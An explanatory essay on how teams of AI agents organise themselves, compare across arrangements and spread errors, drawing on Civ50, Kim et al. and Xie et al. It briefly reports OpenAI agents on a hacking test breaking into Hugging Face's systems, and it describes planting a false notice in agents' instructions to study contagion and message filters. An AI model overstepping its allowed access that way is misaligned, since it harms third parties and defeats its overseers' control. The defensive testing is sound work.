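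One agent with four times the allowance could also check every room, without having to tell anyone which ones it had ruled out. It would take longer, and its context might become so full that it performed worse. Comparing the team with four independent agents doesn't test whether this single agent would do as well as the team. Teams are easiest to justify when the answer is urgent or when no single agent can have all the information.

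Larger models are also trained this way. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. OpenAI's newer agents create their own structures to suit the task. Cursor's experience with equal agents may therefore be a poor guide to models trained this way.

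### How influence becomes unequal

A group that starts without a leader may not stay that way. The American political scientist Jo Freeman gave the classic account in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s about the women's liberation movement. Many groups in the movement rejected leaders and formal rules on principle. Freeman argued that any group that lasts will develop a structure. Without a formal one, influence tends to go to members who are already friends and talk to each other between meetings. They may not intend to run the group, but newcomers can't tell how it makes decisions, and members can't vote these informal leaders out because they hold no official position.

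Freeman's remedy was for groups to make their structure visible. A group should openly give particular people authority over particular tasks, hold them responsible, rotate the tasks and spread information widely. She accepted that a group could do without formal structure if it was small, had a specific task, communicated constantly and needed little specialisation. Four copies of the same model exchanging four numbers meet these conditions well, but a firm with twelve branches and several trades does not.

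The essay draws on Freeman's experience of the movement rather than measurements. Decentralised autonomous organisations are easier to measure, because a public blockchain usually records who holds their voting tokens. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in ten major organisations of this kind, fewer than 1 per cent of the holders had 90 per cent of the voting power.

Inequality arises differently here, because the rules themselves allow one member to have thousands of times as many votes as another. Low turnout makes this worse. If holders of only 9 per cent of the tokens vote, someone with 5 per cent of all tokens can decide the matter alone. The figures are imprecise because one person can use several blockchain addresses and one address can hold tokens for many people. Publishing the structure, as Freeman recommended, makes such concentration visible but doesn't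 prevent it.

### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In an experiment called Civ50, a leader emerged quickly among AI agents. Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents, put 50 agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, build shelters and avoid monsters at night. All the agents ran the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, they could exchange messages, consult a directory of names and save plans in a shared space. The researchers told them only to build a thriving civilisation and assigned no roles.

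An agent named Ada was at the top of the directory. Of the 49 other agents, 46 sent their first direct message to her, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, which dates the researchers' report to late October 2026. If each agent had picked a name at random, Ada would have received about one of these first messages on average. She received 616 messages in total over the three hours, or about one every 18 seconds. She drew up a settlement plan and began to decide what to do about building, storage and who did what. Other agents asked her permission before acting.

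The agents were copies of one model looking at the same list, so most of them made the same choice and wrote to Ada. Because so many had written to her, she then knew more about the colony than anyone else, and the agents had a good reason to write to her again. This is enough to explain the pattern without friendships or special abilities. Fifty people with the same list would probably have spread their first messages more widely, since some would have written to a friend or to someone nearby.

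The start of this process would be easy to change. Jha and colleagues drew new names for their agents in every attempt and showed each agent its teammates in a different order, so that no convention could form around a particular name. Civ50 had only one run, with one model. Repeating it with a shuffled directory would show whether the group settles on a different leader, several leaders or none.

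The colony began by cutting down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. Then 22 agents died in the first night. An agent that died lost little more than its equipment, because it returned to the game immediately, but the colony became extremely cautious. After the third night, Ada told the agents to stop digging and exploring far away and to wait in closed, lit shelters for safe tasks. This protected them from monsters but reduced the supply of food, and the agents responded with more administration. One kept a record of who was hungry and which chest held which fish.

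Ada once threw a cooked chicken to a hungry agent, but another agent picked it up and ate it. The colony reviewed the incident and decided that food must go into labelled chests. The word "throw" had appeared in 7 messages before the incident and appeared in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings. The rule was a response to one lost meal, but like an old claim in a shared file, it stayed in place because nothing made it lapse.

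The best-known detail, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, is that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. This is a good illustration of how coordination takes up agents' time, but the four used only 44 minutes between them, about half a per cent of the whole colony's 9,000. Keeping a large part of the colony waiting in shelters surely took up far more.

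Civ50 makes Cursor's diagnosis look less certain. Lin attributed the coding agents' caution to the lack of a hierarchy, but the Minecraft agents formed one and became cautious too, partly on their leader's orders. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, and Ada became leader by accident; she was not a planner instructed to pursue difficult goals. Still, a group can apparently have a leader who gives permission while nobody takes responsibility for the result.

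### Groups that organised differently

A leader doesn't always appear. *When Agents Coordinate* looked for channels that carried significantly more messages than an even spread would produce. In teams of eight, it found none among 1,170 channels on the distributed task and 2 among 1,077 on the chained task. Naming one agent as coordinator did not change this. One possible reason is that an agent can easily keep in touch with seven colleagues but not with 49, so a small team has less use for a central contact.

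The model also affects how agents organise themselves. Civ50 also had a team of 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents play seven games of Mindustry, a game of factory building and combat, against a team of 50 Claude Opus 5.5 agents. The GPT agents tended to divide the work and collaborate on shared goals. The Claude agents had a single leader but approved strategies through a system of proposals. The GPT team won six of the seven games, but this doesn't show that its organisation was better, because the teams also ran different models.

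Agents can also gain influence through what they discover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems, and about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* argues that leaders there, such as the agent that first proposed the idea, emerged almost entirely because of the information they found and shared. This kind of influence fits Hayek's argument better than Ada's did, because it goes to whoever knows something useful. But it offers no protection if the useful information serves a harmful plan.

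The largest groups of AI agents have no common task. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit and opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has over two million registered agents. They write posts, comment and vote, but nobody assigns them joint work.

Attention on Moltbook is very uneven. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) reports that the network has a few hubs with many spokes and little two-way exchange, so that the site works more like broadcasting than conversation. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Feng et al., 2026), which also analysed the network, found that agents with high vote scores from other members connected otherwise separate parts of it. These agents are influential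 in that many others see what they write, but unlike Ada, they don't decide who builds what.

Researchers disagree about whether the agents on Moltbook organise themselves. Some report religion-like movements, token economies and the beginnings of government. Others find that the agents hardly adapt to each other and that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on the file in which its owner describes its character. Human involvement complicates both views. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) notes that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people trigger much of the posting.

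*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that part of the disagreement may be explained by whether agents have a shared task with real consequences. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same communication channels, with and without a shared task. Until someone does, Moltbook is better evidence about how attention becomes concentrated than about how a group of equals gets work done.

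## How much to centralise: controlled comparisons

Cursor's experience doesn't show how much its planners helped. Several research groups have now tried controlled comparisons with AI agents, which keep the agents, tasks and tools the same and change only who coordinates.

### Five arrangements on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

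- Independent: three agents attempt the task alone, and a last step merges their answers.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three workers and reviews their results, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate the answer over three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send each other some messages.

Each arrangement attempted four sets of tasks. Finance-Agent contains questions for a junior financial analyst, and WorkBench contains office chores such as managing email and calendars. BrowseComp-Plus requires agents to combine facts from many websites. In PlanCraft, agents make objects in Minecraft from a limited stock of materials. Testing each arrangement on each set with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gives 180 combinations. A later revision adds sets of software repairs and command-line jobs, bringing the total to 260.

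The table shows the results of the first version, from December 2025. The revision repeats the largest gain and the largest loss almost unchanged.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |

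On Finance-Agent, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a gain of 81 per cent. The decentralised team reached 60.9 per cent. On the other three sets, it did better than the centralised team by three to five percentage points. These differences are small compared with the effect of using either team at all, which added more than 25 points on Finance-Agent and took away more than 23 on PlanCraft.

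Many Finance-Agent questions split into parts that agents can work on at the same time, such as a company's revenue, its costs and its competitors. In PlanCraft, each step uses up materials and so changes what the next step can be. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in PlanCraft to messages, which use tokens that the agents needed for reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the independent agents sent each other no messages and lost the most. Splitting a chain of steps among several agents, or merging several attempts at it, probably lowers performance by itself.

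The arrangements seem to have had unequal budgets, although the paper says they were equal. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, whereas the decentralised team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps per round) and the centralised team's workers could take 45. The centralised team must also have used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, because on average it succeeded about as often but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Some of the gain on Finance-Agent may therefore come from extra work, a problem that also affects Anthropic's comparison. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because the teams did worse there despite having more steps.

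The single agent took an average of 7.2 turns (exchanges with the model) per task. The independent team took 11.4, the decentralised team 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Each of the three communicating teams sent about 11 messages per task (turns multiplied by messages per turn), so using an orchestrator did not reduce messaging. This is unsurprising in such small teams, because three equal agents have three possible links between them, as many as an orchestrator has with three workers. The study therefore compares the arrangements at a size where centralising saves very little communication.

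The hybrid team took extra turns but got no better results. It also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the centralised team and 3.2 per cent for the decentralised one.

Kim and colleagues tried larger teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, by two points for OpenAI's models and five each for Google's and Anthropic's. The gaps are small for a test of 100 tasks, but they suggest that a builder who can make only a few calls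 to the best model shouldn't automatically use them for the orchestrator.

### What the 17.2-fold error figure measures

The study's most striking claim is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while centralised coordination limits this to 4.4-fold. The first version defines error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A = E(team) / E(single)

This ratio cannot be 17.2, given the success rates in the same paper. Single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time on average, so they failed 53.4 per cent of the time. Even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of 1/0.534, or about 1.9. The independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.18.

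The revision keeps the figure of 17.2 but redefines it as a "trace-level" measure, taken from records of what the agents wrote while they worked. It adds a task-level measure for failures of the whole task. The two measures can differ because an agent can make a mistake in its working and still reach the right answer, or another agent can correct the mistake. The table compares the revision's trace-level figures with ratios calculated from the average success rates.

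| Arrangement | Errors in the working records (single agent = 1) | Failed tasks (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The revision also contains a much smaller figure: the independent team's rate of factual errors was 4.6 per cent higher than the single agent's. In the teams whose agents checked each other's work, the rate fell by 22.7 per cent on average, and by 31.4 per cent on Finance-Agent, where numbers are easy to verify. The revision therefore reports 4.4 times as many errors for the centralised team by one measure and fewer errors by another.

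The rate of failed tasks matters most when choosing an arrangement. Independent teams failed about 18 per cent more often than single agents, while the other teams failed about as often as single agents. The trace-level figures also predict less than they first seemed to. In the first version of the paper, error amplification did significantly more harm on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but in the revision this effect was no longer significant (p = 0.332).

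The breakdown by type of mistake is more informative. Single agents left out something they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, depending on the tasks or model, compared with 11.2 per cent for the decentralised team and 8.3 per cent for the centralised team. Contradictions followed the same order, at 11.5 per cent for the decentralised team and 9.1 per cent for the centralised one. An orchestrator that reads every worker's results is well placed to catch both omissions and contradictions. However, these are only counts and don't model how a mistake passes from one agent to another.

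### A dial between central and local control

Kim and colleagues compared separate designs, whereas *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varies centralisation with a parameter, d, from 0 to 1. At d = 0, the whole request goes to a centralised system, where a controller plans the steps, picks an agent for each and reviews the results. At d = 1, it goes to a decentralised system, where the agent holding the request does the work, splits it or forwards it to another agent.

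Between these extremes, a coordinator divides the request into pieces and sends each piece to one of the two systems at random. The dial sets both the size of the pieces and the probability q that a piece goes to the decentralised system:

- for d above 0 and up to 0.5, the pieces are small and q = 2d
- for d above 0.5 and below 1, the pieces are larger and q = 2d − 1

At d = 0.3, for example, the pieces are small and q is 0.6. If the coordinator divides the section on the seventh town into ten small pieces, such as finding the price of bricks, on average six go to the decentralised system and four to the centralised one. At d = 0.8, q is also 0.6, but the pieces are larger, and one might be a description of all the town's suppliers.

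A small change in the dial setting, d, can shift control abruptly between central and local. At d = 0.5 every piece goes to the decentralised system, but at d = 0.5001 only about one in 5,000 does.

Peng and colleagues tested fifteen settings, of which 0.25 and 0.4 are the closest to this example. The same five agents, all running Qwen3-Next-80B, took five reasoning tests. They took one test, MMLU-Pro, twice, each time with stored experience from different training questions, so there were six cases. Each case had two or three runs. In five of the six cases, at least one intermediate setting had a higher average score than both extremes.

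This is what one would expect if the dial made no difference. Thirteen of the fifteen settings are intermediate, so if all fifteen were equally good, the highest score would fall on an intermediate one in

6 × 13/15 = 5.2

cases on average. The chance of at least five such cases would be about 82 per cent. The paper gives no comparison with chance and no significance test. It does warn that the result doesn't show that mixing the two systems causes the gains.

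The best settings support this warning, because most of them hardly mix the systems. The best setting was 0.5001 on R-Bench-T, a set of graduate-level questions, and 0.0001 on SMFR, a set of problems involving two investors. Both settings send almost every piece to the centralised system. MMLU-Pro, when run with experience from another test, scored highest at 0.5, where every piece goes to the decentralised system. Only AIME, a mathematics competition, had a single best setting that substantially mixed the two (d = 0.6, q = 0.2). MMLU-Pro with its own experience had two equally good settings, one mixed and one almost entirely centralised.

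The published scores for settings with q very close to 0 or 1 show how each system does with pieces of the same size, so we can separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of who coordinates it. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Test | Whole request, centralised | Whole request, decentralised | Larger pieces, centralised | Larger pieces, decentralised | Small pieces, centralised | Small pieces, decentralised |
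|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 88.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| AIME | 61.9 | 48.1 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, BBH experience | 66.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, own experience | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 58.6 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| R-Bench-T | 55.8 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 69.8 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 4.2 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 41.1 | 34.4 |

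On R-Bench-T and SMFR, dividing the request raised the score for both systems, by more than run-to-run variation would explain. It also narrowed the average gap between the two systems, from 22 points for whole requests to 10 for larger pieces and 5 for small ones. Small pieces need little coordination, so it matters less who coordinates them. Their results also varied less from run to run.

Some of the extreme scores need another explanation. It is hard to believe that the centralised system solves 22 per cent of BBH puzzles when it receives them whole and 75 per cent when they have already been split up. Whole requests skip the coordinator's last step, assembling the final answer, so some of these failures may come from answers in the wrong form. The scores for MMLU-Pro with its own experience are also unreliable because they come from only two runs, which differed by 36 points at d = 1.

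The two systems also differ in that the centralised one checks and refines each draft and generates text with more randomness. Peng and colleagues also didn't test a single agent, so their results can't show whether any of the fifteen settings was worth the coordination it required.

After practice on similar questions, the system with a controller and the one without used the five agents in almost the same proportions. Peng and colleagues compared how often each system used each agent, on a scale from 0 (the same proportions) to 1 (no overlap). On MMLU-Pro, the difference was 0.583 when the systems' experience came from BBH and 0.015 when it came from MMLU-Pro itself. The choice of agent may not have mattered much, because all five ran the same model and differed mainly in how the system described their abilities.

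### Separating roles, coordination and algorithm

Changing an arrangement from a hierarchy to a debate changes both the agents' roles and the method of combining their answers. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes software that specifies the two separately. One part defines the organisation, including its roles, the model that fills each role, which agent is accountable for the result, and a coordination mechanism from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's list of five, such as direct supervision or mutual adjustment. A separate part contains the algorithm that combines the agents' work, and any organisation can run with any of six such algorithms.

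Chen and colleagues tested three versions of a team that were identical except for a label making the chair, the critic or nobody accountable. When the agents voted or debated, the label could not affect the scores, because those algorithms never use it. The three versions' scores still differed by an average of 0.17 within a single run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score came from only ten questions, so this difference is due to chance.

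Accountability did matter with an algorithm called LLM-Blender, in which the accountable agent writes the final answer. Making the critic accountable instead of the chair raised the average score on HotpotQA, a test that combines facts from several documents, from 0.34 to 0.42, with a gain in all three repeats. The gain came from changing the model that wrote the answer, because the chair ran GLM-5.2 and the critic ran a DeepSeek model. The model that did better alone was not reliably better at writing the final answer. In a firm, making someone accountable may also change how hard they work, but nothing here suggests that it had this effect on an AI agent.

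The paper also claims that the choice of organisation affects performance, because scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed by up to 0.20 across three ready-made organisations. That is only slightly more than the 0.17 difference that arose by chance between identical organisations. The experiments never varied the coordination mechanism by itself, so they don't show whether supervision works better than mutual adjustment.

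The algorithms allow a rough comparison instead. Voting resembles Kim and colleagues' independent team, debate resembles the decentralised one, and plan-and-execute, which divides a task before agents work on it, is closest to the centralised one. On GSM8K, debate and plan-and-execute both scored 0.90 and voting scored 0.60. On HotpotQA, plan-and-execute scored 0.54, debate 0.36 and voting 0.33. The best single model for each test scored 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.53 on HotpotQA, so the best algorithms improved on single models by at most 0.01.

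Chen and colleagues also weigh quality against cost, with a reward

r = quality − 0.3 × cost

where cost is the number of calls to a model relative to debate, the most expensive algorithm. Voting needs a third as many calls as debate, and plan-and-execute five-sixths as many. On GSM8K, plan-and-execute would then earn 0.65, debate 0.60 and voting 0.50. On the programming test HumanEval, where all three had perfect scores, voting would win with 0.90 simply because it is cheapest.

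A learning program that picks an algorithm for each task scored an average of 0.708 over 400 simulated tasks, compared with 0.669 for always using the best single algorithm. By the end, it picked the right algorithm 82 per cent of the time. But the researchers had decided in advance which algorithm suited each kind of task, based on earlier papers, so the simulation tests whether the program can learn those pairings, not whether they are correct. On 18 real tasks, the program settled mostly on one algorithm that used few resources.

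### Which features of a task predict the better arrangement

Whether the parts of a task can proceed separately seems to matter most. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have nearly the same complexity score in Kim and colleagues' scheme (0.407 and 0.419), yet teams did far better on Finance-Agent and far worse on PlanCraft. This agrees with Thompson's distinction between pooled and sequential work, and with Carlini's agents getting stuck on the Linux kernel. But the comparison covers only a few sets of tasks, and Kim and colleagues explained the difference after seeing the results. They also adjusted the complexity scores to fit how well the teams had done, so the scores aren't independent evidence.

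Their most specific rule is that once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, adding more agents helps little or does harm. Results from the original four task sets don't determine the threshold that precisely. The single agent scored 32 and 35 per cent on the sets where teams had their best results, and 57 and 63 per cent on the others, so any threshold between 35 and 57 would separate them equally well. On the two sets added in the revision, the rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, which is encouraging, although each combination had only 20 tasks.

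The support for this rule is weaker than the revision suggests by calling it its firmest statistical result. The 260 combinations come from only six sets of tasks, and allowing for this makes many effects uncertain. The term that remains clearly significant (p = 0.004) is the single agent's success rate itself, which may only reflect that easy tasks are easy for teams too. The rule, that extra agents help less when the single agent already does well, depends on a different term, which has p = 0.105. The effect behind a warning against teams for jobs that need many tools also loses its significance (p = 0.205).

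Among newer models, those that scored lower alone also gained more from working in a team. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. Part of this difference could be chance, because a single agent that scores low by bad luck will also seem to gain more from a team. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks and useful mainly for harder ones.

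It is much harder to predict which kind of team will do better. Kim and colleagues' equation picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations they had set aside to test it. For the three newer models it picked the hybrid team every time, but a centralised or decentralised team always did better. On the same tasks, the best team was decentralised for Gemini 3.0 Pro and centralised for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Central control may help more when the pieces are large, since Peng and colleagues' centralised system did better on larger pieces in five of six cases, though once by only 0.2 points. The laptop experiment suggests that its benefit also depends on whether the manager can check the work. No one has tested either idea directly.

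Someone building a system can test with few tasks whether a team does much better than a single agent, but needs many more to choose between a centralised and a decentralised team. If a team would raise the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent, as on Finance-Agent, testing each arrangement on about 45 tasks gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent, about the largest gap between the centralised and decentralised teams, takes nearly 1,500 tasks for each.

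## How errors spread between agents and where they are caught

A team's success rate tracks how often it fails, but not how one agent's mistake reaches the final result. That depends partly on whether the agents only hand in their own work or also read each other's.

### Separate parts and one checker

Suppose a builder orders a garage as a kit. Five branches of the merchant each prepare one part, and the builder can't finish the garage if any part is wrong. If each branch makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n parts is wrong is

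1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five branches and an error rate of 5 per cent, this is 22.6 per cent. Now suppose that head office inspects every part and catches a share d of the errors. The chance of failure falls to

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If head office catches 60 per cent of the errors, the garage fails 9.6 per cent of the time.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives both formulas for AI agents and gives an upper bound for each. The ratio of the chance of failure to p can't exceed n without a checker, or n(1 − d) with one. For the garage, the ratio is 4.5 without the inspection (the bound is 5) and 1.9 with it (the bound is 2).

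The bounds assume that errors are independent, that one surviving error spoils the whole result, and that the checker catches about the same share of errors in every part. The formula also implies that the checker repairs everything it catches and never damages a sound part. If head office also spoiled 2 per cent of the sound parts, the garage would fail 18 per cent of the time, and at just over 3 per cent the inspection would do more harm than good. In the laptop experiment, writers weakened their claims when a manager asked for revisions, which shows that such damage can happen.

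A checker also has to catch a larger share of errors as the job gains parts. With twelve parts, it would need to catch 83 per cent of errors to keep the failure rate at 9.6 per cent. An error does less damage in pooled work, such as the report on twelve towns, than in the garage.

Banu's ratio compares a team that does five parts with an agent that does one. A single agent with the same error rate would also fail 22.6 per cent of the time if it prepared all five parts, so the ratio for the same work is 1 and the extra agents add no errors. The formulas show that jobs with many parts are risky and that checking helps, whether one agent does the work or five. Banu warns against reading the scaling study's much larger error figures as estimates of n or d.

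### Errors that travel in messages

In the garage example, a mistake stays in the branch that made it. But AI agents read each other's messages, so other agents can base their work on one agent's false claim. For example, a worker might wrongly report that a brick supplier has closed, and the orchestrator might tell the other workers, who then leave that supplier's prices out of their own sections.

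Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this process with a model like those used for epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a particular false claim in round t. In the next round it is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The transmission rate β is the chance that one message from an agent relying on the claim persuades a reader to rely on it too. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round, for whatever reason. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one message persuades the reader.

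While few agents rely on the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ > δ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. For the two networks here, we can find ρ by giving each agent a positive number such that the numbers of the agents it reads always add up to ρ times its own. If five agents all read each other, give each the number 1. Each agent reads four others, so the sum is 4 and ρ = 4. In a star, where a hub exchanges messages with four workers, give the hub 2 and each worker 1. The hub reads four 1s, which is twice its own number, and each worker reads one 2, which is also twice its own, so ρ = 2.

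If β and δ were the same in both networks, the fully connected group would therefore be more vulnerable. With a correction rate of 0.3, an error would grow in the fully connected group once β exceeded 0.075, but in the star only once β exceeded 0.15. The gap widens as the networks get larger. With fifty agents, the eigenvalue is 49 for the fully connected group and 7 for the star.

To estimate the actual rates, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in groups of five AI agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network.

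| Network | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The star network's smaller eigenvalue did not protect it, because each message was nearly twice as likely to pass the codeword on as in the other network. Workers in a star read only the hub's messages, which may be why they repeated more of what it wrote. Both networks are so far above the threshold that the criterion doesn't show which is safer.

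The criterion is misleading for the chain because it measures long-run growth, and the job finishes in five rounds. The chain's eigenvalue is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so an error can't reinforce itself. But the codeword had to pass each link only once to reach the end, and agents hardly ever dropped it.

The fitted correction rates are also weak evidence about real mistakes, because a random codeword is neither true nor false and the agents had no reason to correct it. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

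### The hub as filter and broadcaster

The model is more useful for showing why it matters where an error starts. The table uses the fitted rates to calculate how many of the five agents, on average, would rely on a claim if one agent relied on it at first.

| Where the claim starts | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The hub of a star | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Any agent in a fully connected group | 2.5 | 3.9 |
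| The first agent in a chain | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| A worker in a star | 1.7 | 3.2 |

A star is the worst of these networks when the hub is wrong, but it is the slowest to spread a worker's error in the first round, because only the hub reads the worker's claim.

The hub can do better than these figures suggest if it is harder to persuade than its workers. Let u be the chance that the hub accepts a worker's claim and v the chance that a worker accepts the hub's. With four workers, the condition for growth becomes

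2√(uv) > δ

If the hub accepts a worker's error with probability u = 0.1 and each worker accepts the hub's with probability v = 0.9, the left side is 0.6, compared with 1.0 if both probabilities were 0.5. Making the hub more sceptical of workers lowers it further but does not reduce the spread of the hub's own mistakes, which would still reach an average of 3.6 of the four workers in a single round.

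Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in LangGraph and CrewAI, two common software packages for building teams with a hub. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. The infection rate was 100 per cent in both systems when the hub received the notice, but only 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI when a worker did. If these rates are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, the hub's filtering can't be the only reason for the low figures. The teams had four members, so a worker that used the notice every time would have produced a rate of 25 per cent by itself. Some workers evidently ignored it or never got a turn.

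The researchers also gave the notice to the agent that starts the work in each of six software packages, which arrange agents in various ways, including chains and groups that share one conversation. In five of the packages, every agent eventually relied on the notice, and in the sixth, an average of 89 per cent did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

These results probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. The notice was in the agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust, and nothing about it looked wrong. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result.

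They also tested software that filters messages between agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a list of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts the list, the software returns the message to its sender for correction. It can check a new claim against outside evidence or forward it with a warning. The researchers planted false claims, sometimes in persuasive wording, and measured how often the final result contained none of them.

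| Protection | Results free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter forwards new claims with a warning | 89% | 21,227 |
| Filter checks new claims from hubs only | 93% | 30,844 |
| Filter checks all new claims | 94% | 57,610 |

Checking only the claims made by hubs, the agents that combine, summarise or decide, worked almost as well as checking every agent's claims and used about half the tokens. This is the expected result if most of the damage comes from a few widely read agents.

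Detecting false claims without blocking them made little difference. Only 3 per cent of results were free of the planted claim, compared with 2 per cent without any protection, and this version used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected team. The comparison favours the filter in one respect, because it could consult a collection of facts that the researchers had built, which a team writing about an unfamiliar market would not have.

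Early correction also leaves less to undo. In one test, agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when a correction arrived at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it arrived at step 6. This figure was almost bound to rise with a later correction, because it counts the work done beforehand. It doesn't measure how often late corrections fail.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

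Instead of appointing a checker, a builder can give several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents must decide whether a supplier's price list is still valid, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵

or 94.2 per cent. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five agents are right.

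Now suppose that half the time all five share a single judgement, because they run the same model and the same phrase in the price list misleads them. In those cases the majority is right only as often as one agent, so overall it is right

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94.2% = 87.1%

of the time. More agents can't solve this. Even with thousands of them, the majority would be right at most 90 per cent of the time.

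Unanimity also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the five agents always judged independently, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the mixed case it is right only 85 per cent of the time. A four-to-one majority is right 98 per cent of the time, because the dissent shows that the agents did not all share one judgement.

Language models share many of their mistakes, even when different companies build them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. In one, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and had more options per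 question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Using models from different companies helps only slightly. After allowing for other features such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in the larger ranking and 2 in the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

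Shared training is only one possible reason that models agree on wrong answers. Some wrong answers are tempting to anybody, so models can agree more often than chance without it. If the answer key is mistaken, two good models will also agree on an answer that is marked wrong. But the reason for the agreement makes little difference to someone who relies on a vote.

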